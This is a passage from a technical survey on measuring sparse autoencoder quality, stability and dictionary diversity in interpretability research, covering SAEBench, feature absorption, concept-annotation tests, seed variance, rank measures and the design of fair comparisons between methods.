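That seems right for comparisons across papers, but these percentages overstate the problem for two methods in one pipeline, because averaging over many latents largely cancels the sampling noise. When Chanin repeated the SAEBench evaluation five times on one SAE, the average over 1,000 latents had a standard deviation of only 0.004. Averaging does not remove the effect of changing the corpus, which can shift the scores of all latents in the same direction. On Pythia, the average simulation score ranged from 0.567 to 0.705 over four corpora.

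Claims about individual latents need repeated draws. A detection score would need to be averaged over about 14 draws on Pythia and about 40 on Apertus to reach an ICC of 0.75, according to the standard formula for the reliability of an average. One high score is therefore weak evidence that a particular non-recurring latent is interpretable. Comparing the average scores of recurring and non-recurring latents is much safer.

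Reading the descriptions cannot replace this check, because they stayed similar even when the scores changed a lot. Van der Ben and colleagues recommend that papers report the corpus, the sampling method, the number of draws, the describing model, and at least one reliability figure.

### Usefulness in a task: the SAEBench suite

Karvonen and colleagues built SAEBench because most papers on new SAE designs showed only that reconstruction had improved at a given sparsity. They trained over 200 SAEs of seven designs on two language models, Gemma-2-2B and Pythia-160M, with identical data in identical order, and ran eight evaluations:

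| Evaluation | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Recovered cross-entropy | How well the language model predicts text from the reconstructions |
| Automated interpretation | How well a description predicts a latent's activity |
| Sparse probing | How well a few latents detect a labelled concept |
| Feature absorption | How much of a general concept has moved into other latents |
| RAVEL | Whether editing latents can change one fact, such as the country Paris is in, and leave others alone, such as its language |
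| Spurious correlation removal (SCR) | Whether deleting a few latents stops a classifier from using an unwanted cue |
| Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) | Whether deleting the latents for one class harms only the classifier for that class |
| Unlearning | Whether suppressing latents removes hazardous biology knowledge and little else |

A full evaluation of an SAE with 16,000 latents takes about an hour on a single consumer graphics card, after just under two hours of one-time preparation.

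The **sparse probing** evaluation consists of 35 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a short biography describes someone in a given profession. For each task, the code averages every latent's activity over each text and selects the k latents whose averages differ most between positive and negative examples. Suppose one latent averages 1.8 on biographies of dentists and 0.2 on the rest, while another averages 0.9 and 0.7. With k = 1, the code picks the first. It then trains a simple classifier on that latent alone and reports its accuracy on new texts. High accuracy at k = 1 means a single latent tracks the concept. On Gemma, a classifier trained on raw activation coordinates instead of latents reached an accuracy of about 0.65, and every SAE did clearly better.

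Chanin points out that the test does not penalize a latent for being weakly active on many unrelated texts, because the classifier sets its own threshold.

**Feature absorption** can occur when an SAE has one latent for words that start with S and another for the word "short". Both should activate on "short", but the S latent is redundant there because "short" always starts with S. Training for sparsity therefore favors adding the S direction to the "short" atom and leaving the S latent off. The S latent then activates on nearly all S words but misses a few for no apparent reason.

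To measure this, Karvonen and colleagues first train a classifier on the raw activations to find the direction for each initial letter. They identify the main latents for that letter by sparse probing. For each word that the classifier gets right, they check whether the main latents supply the full amount of the letter direction. If they don't and other latents fill in, the word's score is

absorption = A / (A + M)

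where M is the contribution of the main latents along the letter direction and A that of the others. If the S latent contributes 0.5 on "short" and the "short" latent 1.5, the score is 0.75. If five of 100 S words score 0.75 and the rest score 0, average absorption is 0.0375. The charts show one minus this value, so higher is better.

Dead latents can distort measurements of absorption. In the post that launched the suite, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024) reported that ReLU SAEs had comparatively little absorption. After they improved the training recipe, ReLU SAEs had the most absorption of any design. They now attribute the earlier result to a high share of dead latents.

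High absorption may also partly reflect a mismatch between the alphabet and the way the SAE divides up the vocabulary, rather than a broken letter concept. In *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) examined 36 of the SAEBench SAEs on the first-letter task. For each letter, they took the narrowest latent that was active on at least 70% of the letter's tokens. Its activity matched the letter in only 5% of cases. The latent for B also responded to "getBean" and "listBox", so its concept was closer to "B near the start". In one SAE, the S latent missed 682 tokens, and 306 of them activated a latent for the fragment "st", which also responded to "estanding".

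In the same experiment, a simple rule describing the B latent scored 0.93 on held-out tokens but had an F1 of only 0.55 on the whole vocabulary. F1 combines the share of selected items that are correct with the share of correct items that are selected. In automated interpretation, a label can therefore pass a small test and still be wrong about much of what a latent does.

**Spurious correlation removal.** The data here are short biographies with a profession and a gender. Karvonen and colleagues train a classifier to tell professors from nurses, but all the professors in its training set are men and all the nurses are women, so it learns to use gender as a cue. They then find the latents most associated with gender, set them to zero and test the classifier on a balanced set:

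SCR = (accuracy after deletion − accuracy before) / (accuracy of an unbiased classifier − accuracy before)

If accuracy rises from 0.65 to 0.80, and a classifier trained on balanced data reaches 0.95, the score is 0.15/0.30 = 0.5. The score is good only if a few latents hold most of the information about gender and little about profession. The main results come from deleting 20 latents.

### Matryoshka SAEs and the older measures

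SAEBench's main finding is that Matryoshka SAEs do well on measures of concept quality but would be rejected if judged only on reconstruction. These SAEs train nested dictionaries of increasing size. The smallest has to reconstruct the input on its own, which pushes its latents towards general concepts, and the larger ones add detail. With 65,000 latents on Gemma and an L0 between 40 and 200, Matryoshka SAEs were best or nearly best on absorption, RAVEL, sparse probing, SCR and TPP, but TopK and BatchTopK SAEs had better recovered cross-entropy at the same sparsity.

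The difference grew with dictionary size. From 4,000 to 65,000 latents, most other designs got worse on absorption and SCR, while Matryoshka SAEs generally improved on SCR and got only slightly worse on absorption. Karvonen and colleagues suspect that a larger dictionary usually splits general concepts into narrow pieces and that nesting prevents this. The SCR advantage did not appear on the much smaller Pythia-160M, which they think may represent professions and demographics too weakly for the test to work.

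Two of the five wins, those on SCR and TPP, are now much weaker evidence of quality. Chanin, a co-author of SAEBench, checked its scores on synthetic activations built from 16,384 known directions, using 35 trained SAEs and a perfect one that had the true atoms and codes. With ten deleted latents, the perfect SAE scored lower on SCR than 11 of the trained ones. With 50 or more, SCR tended to be lower for SAEs that had recovered the true directions better. TPP with ten deleted latents had essentially no correlation with how well an SAE recovered the true directions. On Gemma, with 500 deleted latents, both scores fell as training went on, so untrained SAEs scored higher than trained ones.

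Chanin recommends against using either score, so the case for Matryoshka SAEs rests on RAVEL, sparse probing and absorption. The audit did not cover absorption. The case is still reasonable, and it shows that designs can rank differently on reconstruction than on tests of whether concepts are separate.

### Testing latents against human annotations

Image collections with detailed labels make it possible to test concepts without a language model as judge. In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) used bird photographs labelled with attributes such as belly pattern, and everyday scenes labelled with the objects in them. They trained SAEs with 128 to 4,096 latents on the outputs of two vision models, CLIP and DINOv2. For each image, a latent counts as on or off, and an attribute as present or absent. F1 measures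 how well the two agree.

Matching each attribute to one latent fails when an SAE has split the attribute between several. Klotz and colleagues therefore build small groups of latents with a procedure they call Fully-Binary Matching Pursuit. Suppose that images 1 to 6 of ten show a striped belly:

| Latent | Active on images | F1 with the attribute | F1 with the images latent A missed |
|---|---|---|---|
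| A | 1, 2, 3 | 0.67 | |
| B | 1, 2, 3, 8 | 0.60 | 0 |
| C | 4, 5, 7 | 0.44 | 0.67 |

1. The procedure picks A, which has the highest F1.
2. It removes the images that A covers, which leaves 4, 5 and 6.
3. It picks the latent that best matches the remaining images. This is C, even though B has a higher F1 with the attribute as a whole.
4. It counts the group as on if either latent is on. The F1 of A and C together is 0.83, whereas A and B would reach only 0.60.
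5. It stops when another latent would no longer raise the F1, or when the group reaches its maximum size, which was three in the main experiments.

Groups matched the annotations better than single latents for every type of SAE. This bears on agreement between runs too. If one run has a single latent for striped bellies and another run splits the concept in two, Hungarian matching will find at most a partial match. Both runs can still do well against the annotations, which would show that they captured the same concept with different atoms. (Larger dictionaries match more attributes by luck, so Klotz and colleagues subtract the score of an untrained SAE.)

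A match is only a correlation, so a latent for open water might match the shape of a duck's bill because ducks are often on water. For a stricter test, Klotz and colleagues used an image-editing model to make pairs of pictures that differ in one respect. In pairs of bird pictures, one attribute replaces another, and in pairs of scenes, one object is removed. Latents matched to an added attribute should turn on, and those matched to a removed attribute should turn off. The Targeted Attribute Perturbation Alignment Score (TAPAScore) is the average change in the first group minus the average change in the second.

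Suppose 100 pairs change a solid belly to a striped one. The "striped" latents turn on in 50 pairs and off in five, for an average change of 0.45. The "solid" latents turn off in 40 and on in ten, for an average change of −0.30. The score is 0.45 + 0.30 = 0.75. Latents unrelated to the belly would score about zero.

Larger dictionaries often did worse on this test even when they matched the annotations better. For TopK SAEs on CLIP activations of the birds, the match with the annotations kept improving up to 2,048 latents, but the TAPAScore peaked early and then fell sharply. On the everyday scenes, the score also fell at large dictionary sizes for TopK, BatchTopK and JumpReLU SAEs, though for JumpReLU only at 4,096 latents.

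There were exceptions. JumpReLU SAEs stayed roughly level on the birds, and Matryoshka SAEs kept improving on the scenes up to 2,048 latents, although they scored lower overall than the other types. Klotz and colleagues recommend moderate sizes, but their largest dictionary is about as big as the smallest in SAEBench, so the turning points they found probably do not carry over to language models. More generally, a better match with labels can coincide with a worse response to actual changes in the image.

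### How much quality scores vary with the seed

Quality scores depend on random seeds in two ways, because both the evaluation and the training involve chance. Chanin measured the first kind by evaluating one Gemma Scope SAE five times. From the standard deviation s of the five scores, a difference between two SAEs that each had a single evaluation has to exceed about 3.93 × s to be reliable at the 95% level:

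| Score | Average | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|
| sae-probes, one latent | 0.763 | 0.004 |
| RAVEL, combined score | 0.706 | 0.004 |
| Automated interpretation | 0.839 | 0.016 |
| SCR, ten latents | 0.174 | 0.031 |
| Sparse probing, one latent | 0.722 | 0.035 |
| TPP, 50 latents | 0.094 | 0.083 |

The sae-probes score is a later variant of sparse probing that uses 113 datasets instead of five and tunes its classifiers more carefully. It was the most reliable score in the audit, and its threshold at one latent is about a ninth of the original version's.

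These thresholds don't cover the variation between training runs. To measure that variation, Chanin trained four variants of a Matryoshka SAE, which differed only in the number of nested levels, with three seeds each. Only seven of 34 measures showed differences between the variants that were clearly larger than chance would explain: four measures of reconstruction, sae-probes with one or five latents, and the combined RAVEL score. On ordinary sparse probing with one latent, each seed had a different winner, so a researcher with only one seed could have reported any of three variants as the best. If the winners were random, all three seeds would disagree in three of eight such experiments.

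This affects any claim about how much stability reduces quality. Suppose a method that makes runs agree lowers one-latent sparse probing from 0.72 to 0.70. A paper with one evaluation per method could correctly report no significant loss, but it could not rule out a loss of that size. Reconstruction measures are much more precise, so even a small drop in explained variance will show up. The results can therefore misleadingly suggest that stability slightly worsens reconstruction and nothing else, because only the reconstruction measures were precise enough to detect a loss.

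### When the measures disagree

Quality measures often disagree, and some of the disagreement is noise. When Chanin compared four very different SAEs, the rankings under different measures had an average correlation of 0.44. For four similar Matryoshka variants, the average was 0.08, and the rankings from sparse probing with one latent and with ten had a correlation of −0.4. With only four items per ranking, the exact values mean little. But when two methods are close and the measures disagree about them, running more seeds is better than trying to explain the disagreement.

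Other disagreements between measures arise because the SAEs differ in sparsity or size. In SAEBench, a low L0 often improved automated interpretation scores, while RAVEL and TPP scores were best at values above 400. ReLU SAEs had the worst recovered cross-entropy, but with an L0 above 200 they were the best at one-latent sparse probing. Karvonen and colleagues suggest an L0 of 50 to 150 as a compromise. Two methods with different L0 can each score better on some measures without either being better overall, so the comparison has to be repeated at matched L0.

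If the measures still disagree with enough seeds and equal sparsity, the trade-off is probably real. In SAEBench, larger dictionaries had better recovered cross-entropy and automated interpretation, but for most designs they also had more absorption. This makes sense because a narrow latent is easy to describe, but a dictionary full of narrow latents may lack a dependable one for the general concept. Someone browsing labelled latents may prefer the larger dictionary, while someone who needs a detector for the general concept should prefer the smaller one.

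If explained variance holds steady while recovered cross-entropy falls, the SAE is losing directions that carry little variance but that the network uses. For studying the network's behaviour, the fall in recovered cross-entropy matters more than the steady explained variance. If latents match human labels but don't respond when the image changes, they are still usable for describing a dataset, but there is little reason to expect steering with them to work.

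Karvonen and colleagues advise against merging the measures into one score, because the weights would be arbitrary and the score would hide trade-offs between them. It is better to choose the measure closest to the intended use before seeing the results, and to report explained variance and L0 alongside it. A stabilizing method that still scores well on that measure across several seeds can be a good choice even if its reconstruction is somewhat worse.

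## Measuring the diversity of a dictionary

Stability scores need a diversity check, because runs whose atoms all lie close to the average activation agree almost perfectly even though they find almost nothing. If every atom is within ten degrees of that average, any two are at most 20 degrees apart, so the Hungarian similarity stays above 0.93.

Choi and colleagues' stability score rose when they dropped the penalty on similar atoms. They saw a worse case when they reduced their method to its core, the search for the best code for each input. On CLIP activations, the atom similarity between separate runs was 0.84, higher than with the full method, but only a quarter of the atoms were neither dead nor near-duplicates. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders*, Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) want consistency to become a standard score,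 but they treat coverage and the fragmentation of concepts as separate questions.

### Counting live and distinct atoms

The simplest check is the share of latents that do anything at all:

live share = (number of latents active on at least one evaluation input) / m

The result depends on how much data the evaluation uses. A latent that activates once per million tokens has about a 90% chance of looking dead on a sample of 100,000 tokens.

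Live atoms may still be copies of one another. One way to count the distinct ones is to go through the live atoms in turn, keeping an atom only if its cosine similarity to every atom already kept is below a chosen threshold. The count can depend on the order. For example, if three atoms lie in a plane at 0, 20 and 40 degrees and the threshold is 0.9, starting from 0 degrees keeps the atoms at 0 and 40, for a count of two. Starting from 20 degrees keeps only that atom, for a count of one. It is therefore best to fix the order, for example from the most to the least active latent, and to report the count at several thresholds.

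Dead atoms and near-duplicates can together take up most of a dictionary. On Pythia-160M, the reduced version of Choi and colleagues' method had 9,767 dead atoms and 2,144 near-duplicates, so only 3% of the dictionary's atoms were neither.

### Coherence, stable rank and effective rank

Three other measures need no evaluation data and no threshold. Coherence is the highest similarity between any two atoms of one dictionary. With atoms of length 1, it is

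coherence = max over i ≠ j of |Dᵢ · Dⱼ|

The two rank measures use the singular values of the dictionary matrix, σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ … . The square of σ₁ is the largest sum of the atoms' squared lengths along any single direction. The square of σ₂ is the largest such sum along any direction perpendicular to the first, and so on.

stable rank = (σ₁² + σ₂² + …) / σ₁²

effective rank = exp(−Σ pₖ log pₖ), where pₖ = σₖ / (σ₁ + σ₂ + …)

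For m atoms of length 1, the squared singular values add up to m. Four such atoms are enough to show how the measures behave:

| Four atoms of length 1 | Squared singular values | Stable rank | Effective rank | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All equal | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Two orthogonal pairs of copies | 2, 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Three copies and one orthogonal atom | 3, 1 | 1.33 | 1.93 | 1 |
| All orthogonal | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 4 | 4 | 0 |

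For example, the two pairs have a sum of 4 and a largest value of 2, so their stable rank is 4/2 = 2. The two ranks differ in the third row because stable rank depends heavily on the strongest direction, while effective rank depends on all the singular values.

Coherence is 1 in three of the four rows because a single pair of identical atoms is enough to raise it to 1. A dictionary of 2,000 atoms has about two million pairs, and coherence measures only the most similar one. *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025), which introduced the MP-SAE, instead examines the distribution of all pairwise inner products, which shows whether near-copies are common.

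Both ranks measure how evenly the atoms spread over the space, but they can miss duplicates, so the number of distinct atoms must also be reported. If every atom in a dictionary appears twice, all squared singular values double and both ranks stay the same. Neither rank can exceed the dimension of the activations either, so in a 768-dimensional space they cannot show whether 16,000 atoms are distinct.

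### Two readings of a low rank

Researchers disagree about whether a high rank is good. The disagreement matters most for the archetypal SAE of Fel and colleagues, which builds each atom as a weighted average of data points (in practice, k-means centroids). A relaxed version lets atoms deviate slightly from these averages. They reported that the relaxed version was far more stable than a TopK SAE, with nearly the same reconstruction quality. They also compared the structure of six 2,000-atom dictionaries trained on the vision model DINOv2. Semi-NMF and convex NMF are variants of non-negative matrix factorization that accept activations with negative entries.

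| Method | Stable rank | Effective rank | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 SAE | 86.8 | 363 | 0.838 |
| TopK SAE | 141.6 | 372 | 0.728 |
| JumpReLU SAE | 128.0 | 371 | 0.560 |
| Semi-NMF | 5.38 | 186 | 0.999 |
| Convex NMF | 6.65 | 289 | 0.999 |
| Relaxed archetypal SAE | 5.89 | 310 | 0.973 |

Fel and colleagues treat a lower rank as better because they think a dictionary with few effective dimensions is likely to be organized internally, for example with narrower concepts derived from broad ones. Of two dictionaries that reconstruct about equally well, they prefer the more structured one. Some of their examples fit this view. The relaxed archetypal SAE, for instance, had separate concepts for the ears, face, body and paws of rabbits.

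A low rank can also be read the opposite way, as a sign of redundancy. Dhimoïla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Modal Redundancy and the Geometry of Vision-Language Embeddings*, compute the same two ranks and treat higher values as better because they suggest a high diversity of concepts. Thomas Fel is an author of both papers. The coherence column is also hard to reconcile with the first reading, because the relaxed archetypal SAE has the highest coherence of the four SAEs, and Fel and colleagues describe high coherence as a sign that several atoms encode nearly the same feature.

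Stable rank alone is not enough to measure diversity, because very different dictionaries can have the same stable rank. For example, a dictionary might have 2,000 unit-length atoms in ten families of 200, where the families' parent directions are perpendicular and each atom is an equal mix of its parent and a direction of its own. The strongest direction then holds half the squared length of 200 atoms, so the stable rank is 2,000/100 = 20. A dictionary with 100 exact copies of each of 20 perpendicular atoms also has a stable rank of 20, even though it has only 20 distinct atoms while the first has 2,000 in a sensible hierarchy. Effective rank distinguishes the two dictionaries. In a 768-dimensional space, it is over 600 for the first and 20 for the second.

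By that standard, the relaxed archetypal SAE has not collapsed, because its effective rank is 83% of the TopK value. Its low stable rank means only that one direction holds 17% (1/5.89) of the atoms' total squared length, compared with 0.7% for TopK.

### Could a shared offset produce these numbers?

A dominant direction could reflect the mean activation rather than hierarchy or copying. This is the same shared offset that inflates cosine similarities between runs. The published figures allow a rough test, though its result is inferred rather than measured.

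Suppose the relaxed archetypal dictionary differed from the TopK dictionary only by an added component that is common to all atoms and makes up a share s of each atom's squared length. Two atoms with an original similarity of c would then have a similarity of s + (1 − s)c.

1. **Stable rank.** The common direction holds at least a share s of the total squared length, so the stable rank is at most 1/s. A value of 5.89 requires s to be only about 0.17. The uncentred DINOv2 centroids that Brzozowski and Chung measured had an average similarity of 0.298, which would cap the stable rank at 3.4. An offset of realistic size is more than sufficient.
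2. **Effective rank.** The offset adds one large singular value to several hundred others. With s = 0.17, it would lower the effective rank from 372 to about 360, not to 310.
3. **Coherence.** The closest pair of TopK atoms would go from 0.728 to 0.17 + 0.83 × 0.728 = 0.77. To reach 0.973, s would have to be 0.90, and the stable rank would then be 1.1 at most.

An offset could therefore explain the most striking number in the table but not the other two. At least two atoms of the relaxed archetypal SAE really are close together, and its atoms are spread somewhat less evenly than those of TopK. The coherence of 0.973 could come from one such pair or from thousands.

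It is also uncertain whether the data had an offset. Fel and colleagues write that they standardized the activations, which would have removed the mean, but Brzozowski and Chung found no such step in the public code. Their own figure for the centroids comes from images of rabbits only. Anyone with the trained dictionary could check by subtracting the average atom from every atom, rescaling to length 1 and recomputing the ranks. If the stable rank rose to near 140, the low value would be weak evidence about how the concepts are organized.

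A shared component can harm training as well as distort a measure. *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a synthetic test with 1,024 known directions in 256 dimensions, each a mix of an independent direction and a common one. All the methods in the test did well when the directions were independent, but standard training could leave over 95% of the latents dead when the expected similarity between directions was 0.9.

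### Diversity in the codes

A dictionary of distinct atoms may still use them in only a few combinations. To measure this, stack the codes of all evaluation inputs as the rows of a matrix Z. The entry of ZᵀZ for latents i and j is non-zero if the two are active together on at least one input. Fel and colleagues define

connectivity = 1 − (number of non-zero entries in ZᵀZ) / m²

They describe high connectivity as a sign that many different concepts can combine, and report 0.159 for the relaxed archetypal SAE against 0.002 for TopK. But the formula gives the share of concept pairs that are never active together, so a higher value means that fewer pairs combine.

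The reported values match the formula but not the description. The dictionaries were 90% sparse, so an average input activated about 200 of the 2,000 latents. One such input alone makes 40,000 of the four million entries non-zero (1%), so the share of pairs active together cannot be as low as 0.2%. The share must have been 99.8% for TopK and 84.1% for the relaxed archetypal SAE, which means the archetypal codes combined fewer pairs of concepts.

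Dead latents raise this score because they are never active together with another latent. The relaxed archetypal SAE had a dead share of 0.02, which accounts for about 0.04 of its score of 0.159. The score also falls towards zero as the evaluation data grow, because a single joint activation counts as much as a million.

*From Flat to Hierarchical* instead uses the effective rank of ZᵀZ, computed from eigenvalues rather than singular values. This gives more weight to latents that are active often and strongly. The effective rank is high when inputs use many different combinations of latents and low when a few combinations recur. *Beyond Redundancy* (2025) uses the average overlap between the sets of latents that tokens activate, with a lower average meaning higher diversity. If each token activates 64 latents and two tokens share 16, their overlap is 0.25.

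Overlap can miss redundancy completely. In MP-SAEs trained on vision-language models, Dhimoïla and colleagues found a group of text-only latents with an average atom similarity of 0.96. No two were ever active together, but at least one was active on 46% of inputs, which was nearly all the text. They were small variations on one constant offset for text. Because different tokens activate different members of the group, these near-copies lower the overlap and make the dictionary look more diverse. They inflate any count of concepts, though they do little harm to reconstruction because, as *From Flat to Hierarchical* points out, atoms that are never active together cannot interfere.

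### Coverage of human concepts

None of these measures shows whether the atoms stand for anything, and even randomly drawn atoms would score well on effective rank and coherence. Atoms that are fairly similar can also differ in meaning. Choi and colleagues compared their method with a ReLU SAE on CLIP and found five atoms with a similarity above 0.7 to a single "beer bottle" atom of the ReLU SAE. The five atoms responded to bottle necks, bubbles, beer in glasses and other details. Their similarity to one another was about 0.5, roughly what one would expect (0.7 × 0.7) if they shared only the beer direction.

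This is feature splitting, in which one broad concept becomes several narrow ones. They likewise found that a larger dictionary had six atoms for golden retrievers, including ones for fur, tails and puppies, where a smaller dictionary had one. Whether the extra atoms add coverage or only fragment a concept depends on the intended use. The atoms' geometry is not enough to determine this, so measuring coverage requires a list of concepts fixed in advance.

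The matching procedure of Klotz and colleagues, which builds a small group of latents for each labelled attribute, supplies most of what is needed:

1. Find the best group for each attribute on one part of the labelled data.
2. Compute each group's F1 on the rest, and subtract what an untrained SAE of the same size achieves.
3. Report the share of attributes that exceed a preset level. Klotz and colleagues average over attributes, but an average can look respectable when half the concepts are missing.
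4. Report the typical group size, which shows fragmentation, and how often one latent serves several attributes, which may show that the SAE has merged concepts that occur together.

Constructed images provide a cleaner list. Fel and colleagues made collages of four objects, drawn from sets of 9 to 20, and trained SAEs with exactly one latent per object. They measured how accurately each object's best latent detected it. On DINOv2, the relaxed archetypal SAE had an average accuracy of 0.945, compared with 0.814 for TopK. This gap is larger than it looks because, with 20 objects, a latent that never activates is already 80% accurate. The result is some evidence that the archetypal constraint can help coverage, regardless of how we interpret the stable rank. However, results from dictionaries of at most 20 atoms are only weak evidence about dictionaries of 2,000.

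Coverage should also be measured against all sampled latents, including those that can't be scored. *D-Scope* (2026) applies SAEs to image generators and scores the visual consistency of the images associated with each latent. Across two generators and five layers, TopK and JumpReLU had similar median scores (0.225 and 0.234). But the scores cover only latents with enough images to judge, which made up 75.3% of the sampled latents for TopK and 6.0% for JumpReLU.

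## Setting up a fair comparison

Scores for agreement, quality and diversity support a claim about a method only if the runs don't differ in other ways that affect those scores. One method may look more stable than another because its runs started from the same atoms, used fewer active latents or trained for longer. To rule out these explanations, a researcher has to make several decisions before training starts.

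### Declare which randomness varies

A new seed can change the starting weights, the order of the training batches, or the sample of data from which the batches come. Papers on stability make different choices:

| Paper | Starting atoms | Batch order |
|---|---|---|
| Paulo and Belrose | Vary | Fixed |
| Song and colleagues | Vary | Fixed |
| Gerasimov and colleagues | Vary | Fixed |
| Fel and colleagues | Fixed | Varies |

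Brzozowski and Chung had to read the code of Song and colleagues to confirm that all runs received the same batches. They also note that Fel and colleagues varied the starting encoder, which affects the atoms only indirectly, through training.

A stability score depends on what varies between training runs. If nothing varies, every method scores a perfect 1, even one that learns nothing. Varying the starting weights tests whether training on the same data produces the same dictionary from different starts. Varying only the batch order tests how much reshuffling changes the result when the starting weights are fixed, which is usually an easier test to pass. Drawing a new sample of data tests whether another team with its own text would find the same atoms. A score of 0.8 on one of these tests therefore can't be compared with 0.8 on another.

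The best headline figure comes from runs that vary all three, because a second team would normally change them all. Varying one at a time shows where the disagreement comes from. Some methods start from k-means centroids, which are identical across runs if the data and clustering seed are the same. Each run of such a method should recompute the centroids from its own sample, or the competing method should start from the same centroids.

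### Plot the distance between runs from step 0

Brzozowski and Chung argue that stabilization is better evidence than stability, because it shows that the data caused runs with different starting points to become more similar. Detecting stabilization requires measuring the distance between the runs throughout training, including before the first step.

For two TopK SAEs with 4,096 latents on Pythia-160M, the average cosine distance from each atom to its nearest neighbour in the other SAE started high and fell to about 0.17 after 50 million tokens. Random atoms in 768 dimensions would be about 0.87 apart by this measure. For two archetypal SAEs that started from the same centroids, the distance stayed at about zero throughout training. Comparing only the final values would make the archetypal SAEs look better, even though their atoms nearly matched from the start.

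Starting runs from the same atoms matters more if training moves the atoms little. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin et al., 2026) tracked a JumpReLU SAE on the language model Gemma-2-2B. After 5% of training, its explained variance was already 0.80, compared with 0.86 at the end, but most atoms still pointed close to their starting directions. Suppose two runs start from the same atoms, and each run moves an atom in a direction unrelated to the other run's, leaving it at a cosine similarity of 0.9 to its start. The two versions of the atom then have a similarity of about 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, which counts as a match at the 0.7 threshold even though training only moved them apart.

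The same experiment suggests that levelled-off reconstruction is a poor reason to stop training, since the atoms may still change a lot. Gerasimov and colleagues varied training from 10 million to 10 billion tokens. The share of unstable latents fell early and levelled off at about 8%, while the share of stable latents was still rising slowly at the end. If the distance between runs is still falling when training stops, the comparison partly measures how fast each method converges.

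### Match everything except the method

The methods should have the same dictionary size, L0 and number of training tokens. Studies often change two of these together. *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examined a different kind of reliability, the probability that a latent active on a text is still active on a paraphrase. For rare latents in TopK SAEs on GPT-2, this probability fell from 0.650 to 0.585 as the dictionary grew from 3,072 to 12,288 latents. But k, which sets L0, grew along with the dictionary, so either could have caused the drop.

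They then trained SAEs with every combination of three dictionary sizes and three values of k, using three seeds for each. These are the averages for rare latents:

| Setting | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| k = 32, 64, 128 | 0.645 | 0.591 | 0.497 |
| Dictionary size = 3,072, 6,144, 12,288 | 0.575 | 0.589 | 0.570 |

Almost all of the decline came from k. Without this design, a reader could have blamed large dictionaries. When dictionary size and k grew together, the decline also increased with training, from 0.9 percentage points after 200,000 tokens to 3.1 after a million and 6.5 after 10 million, so a short pilot would have shown little of it.

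Agreement between runs also depends on k. In the GPT-2 experiments of Gerasimov and colleagues, raising k from 32 to 80 increased the share of unstable latents in TopK SAEs from 5.3% to 11.8%. JumpReLU's share was 4.9% with about 30 active latents and 3.8% with 93. The two methods were nearly tied at the lower L0 but differed threefold at the higher one, so matching L0 at a single value is not enough. A fair comparison plots a curve for each method, using at least three values of L0. Explained variance belongs on the same plot, because two methods with the same L0 may differ in reconstruction quality.

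**Preprocessing.** The methods need the same centring and scaling, and their atoms must be in the same coordinates for comparison. Suppose one pipeline divides each coordinate by its standard deviation, and the standard deviations are 1 and 4. An atom stored as (0.6, 0.8) then points along (0.6, 3.2) in the original coordinates. The cosine similarity between these two vectors is 0.90, although they represent the same atom and should have a similarity of 1. Gerasimov and colleagues avoid this by folding the scaling back into the SAE's weights after training.

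**Tuning effort.** Suppose a team tries 20 settings of its own method and one of its competitor's, and all 21 are equally good. With the evaluation noise that Chanin measured for one-latent sparse probing, the best of the 20 would score about 0.017 above average by luck. Using identical settings for both methods can also be unfair, because a learning rate that suits one may handicap the other. A better rule is to give each method the same number of trials and then score the chosen settings on new seeds and new data. Huang and colleagues did part of this when they tested a remedy for the loss of rare latents, choosing its settings on one collection of texts and confirming a gain of 8.8 percentage points on another.

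**Dead latents.** Paulo and Belrose found TopK SAEs less stable than L1 SAEs even at similar sparsity, while Song and colleagues found them more stable. In a public discussion of their paper, cited by Brzozowski and Chung, Paulo and Belrose suggested that different shares of dead latents may explain part of the conflict. Both methods should therefore be trained with comparable measures against dead latents and evaluated with the same definition of "dead" on the same data. Reporting agreement over all latents as well as over live ones shows whether the ranking depends on that definition.

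### Test the measures on random models

Even well-matched methods can get good scores for reasons unrelated to what the network learned. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested this on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained TopK SAEs on five versions of each model:

| Version | What is different |
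|---|---|
| Trained | Nothing |
| Re-randomized | Random numbers with the same mean and variance replace the entries of every weight matrix |
| Re-randomized, trained embeddings | The same, except that each token keeps its trained input and output vectors |
| Step 0 | The model has its original weights from before training |
| Noise | The trained model receives a new random vector for every token, even when a word repeats |

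They scored 100 latents per SAE by fuzzing, the test with marked tokens. On the largest model, the scores for the trained version and the three random-weight versions overlapped, while the noise version scored close to chance. Reconstruction scores were also often similar. The gap in interpretation scores was larger for small models. Only the 70-million-parameter model was tested with several seeds, so the overlap on the largest model is less certain, despite the number of tests.

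Random weights can preserve structure already in the text. If an input is a sum of a few directions, multiplying it by a random matrix gives a sum of the same few components along new directions. An SAE can find these new directions even though the network has learned nothing. Heap and colleagues also saw signs in toy experiments that random networks make their inputs sparser, but they leave open which effect matters more.

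The latents themselves were different. In a re-randomized model, one responded to "Stark" in Starkville, Tony Stark and a company called Stark Raving Solutions. The language model described it as nouns for people or entities with authority. To detect such latents, Heap and colleagues computed a token entropy:

token entropy = −Σ q(v) log q(v)

Here q(v) is the share of the latent's total activation that falls on token v, measured on its strongest examples. A latent that responds to only one token has an entropy of 0, and one that responds equally to eight tokens has an entropy of log 8 ≈ 2.08. In trained models the entropy rose in later layers, while in the random-weight versions it tended to stay low. The noise version had high entropy but poor descriptions, so high entropy alone doesn't indicate quality. Some latents of the trained model combined high entropy with a good description, as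 one would expect of an abstract concept. Heap and colleagues conclude only that a good average interpretation score doesn't prove that SAEs succeed on trained models.

Agreement between runs did better on this kind of test. In the random-weight GPT-2 control of Gerasimov and colleagues, few latents recurred across runs, but interpretation scores could still be high. One possible reason so few recurred is that GPT-2 has about 50,000 tokens and these SAEs had 16,384 latents, so each run may have picked different tokens. If so, the result could change with dictionary size. It also comes from only one architecture.

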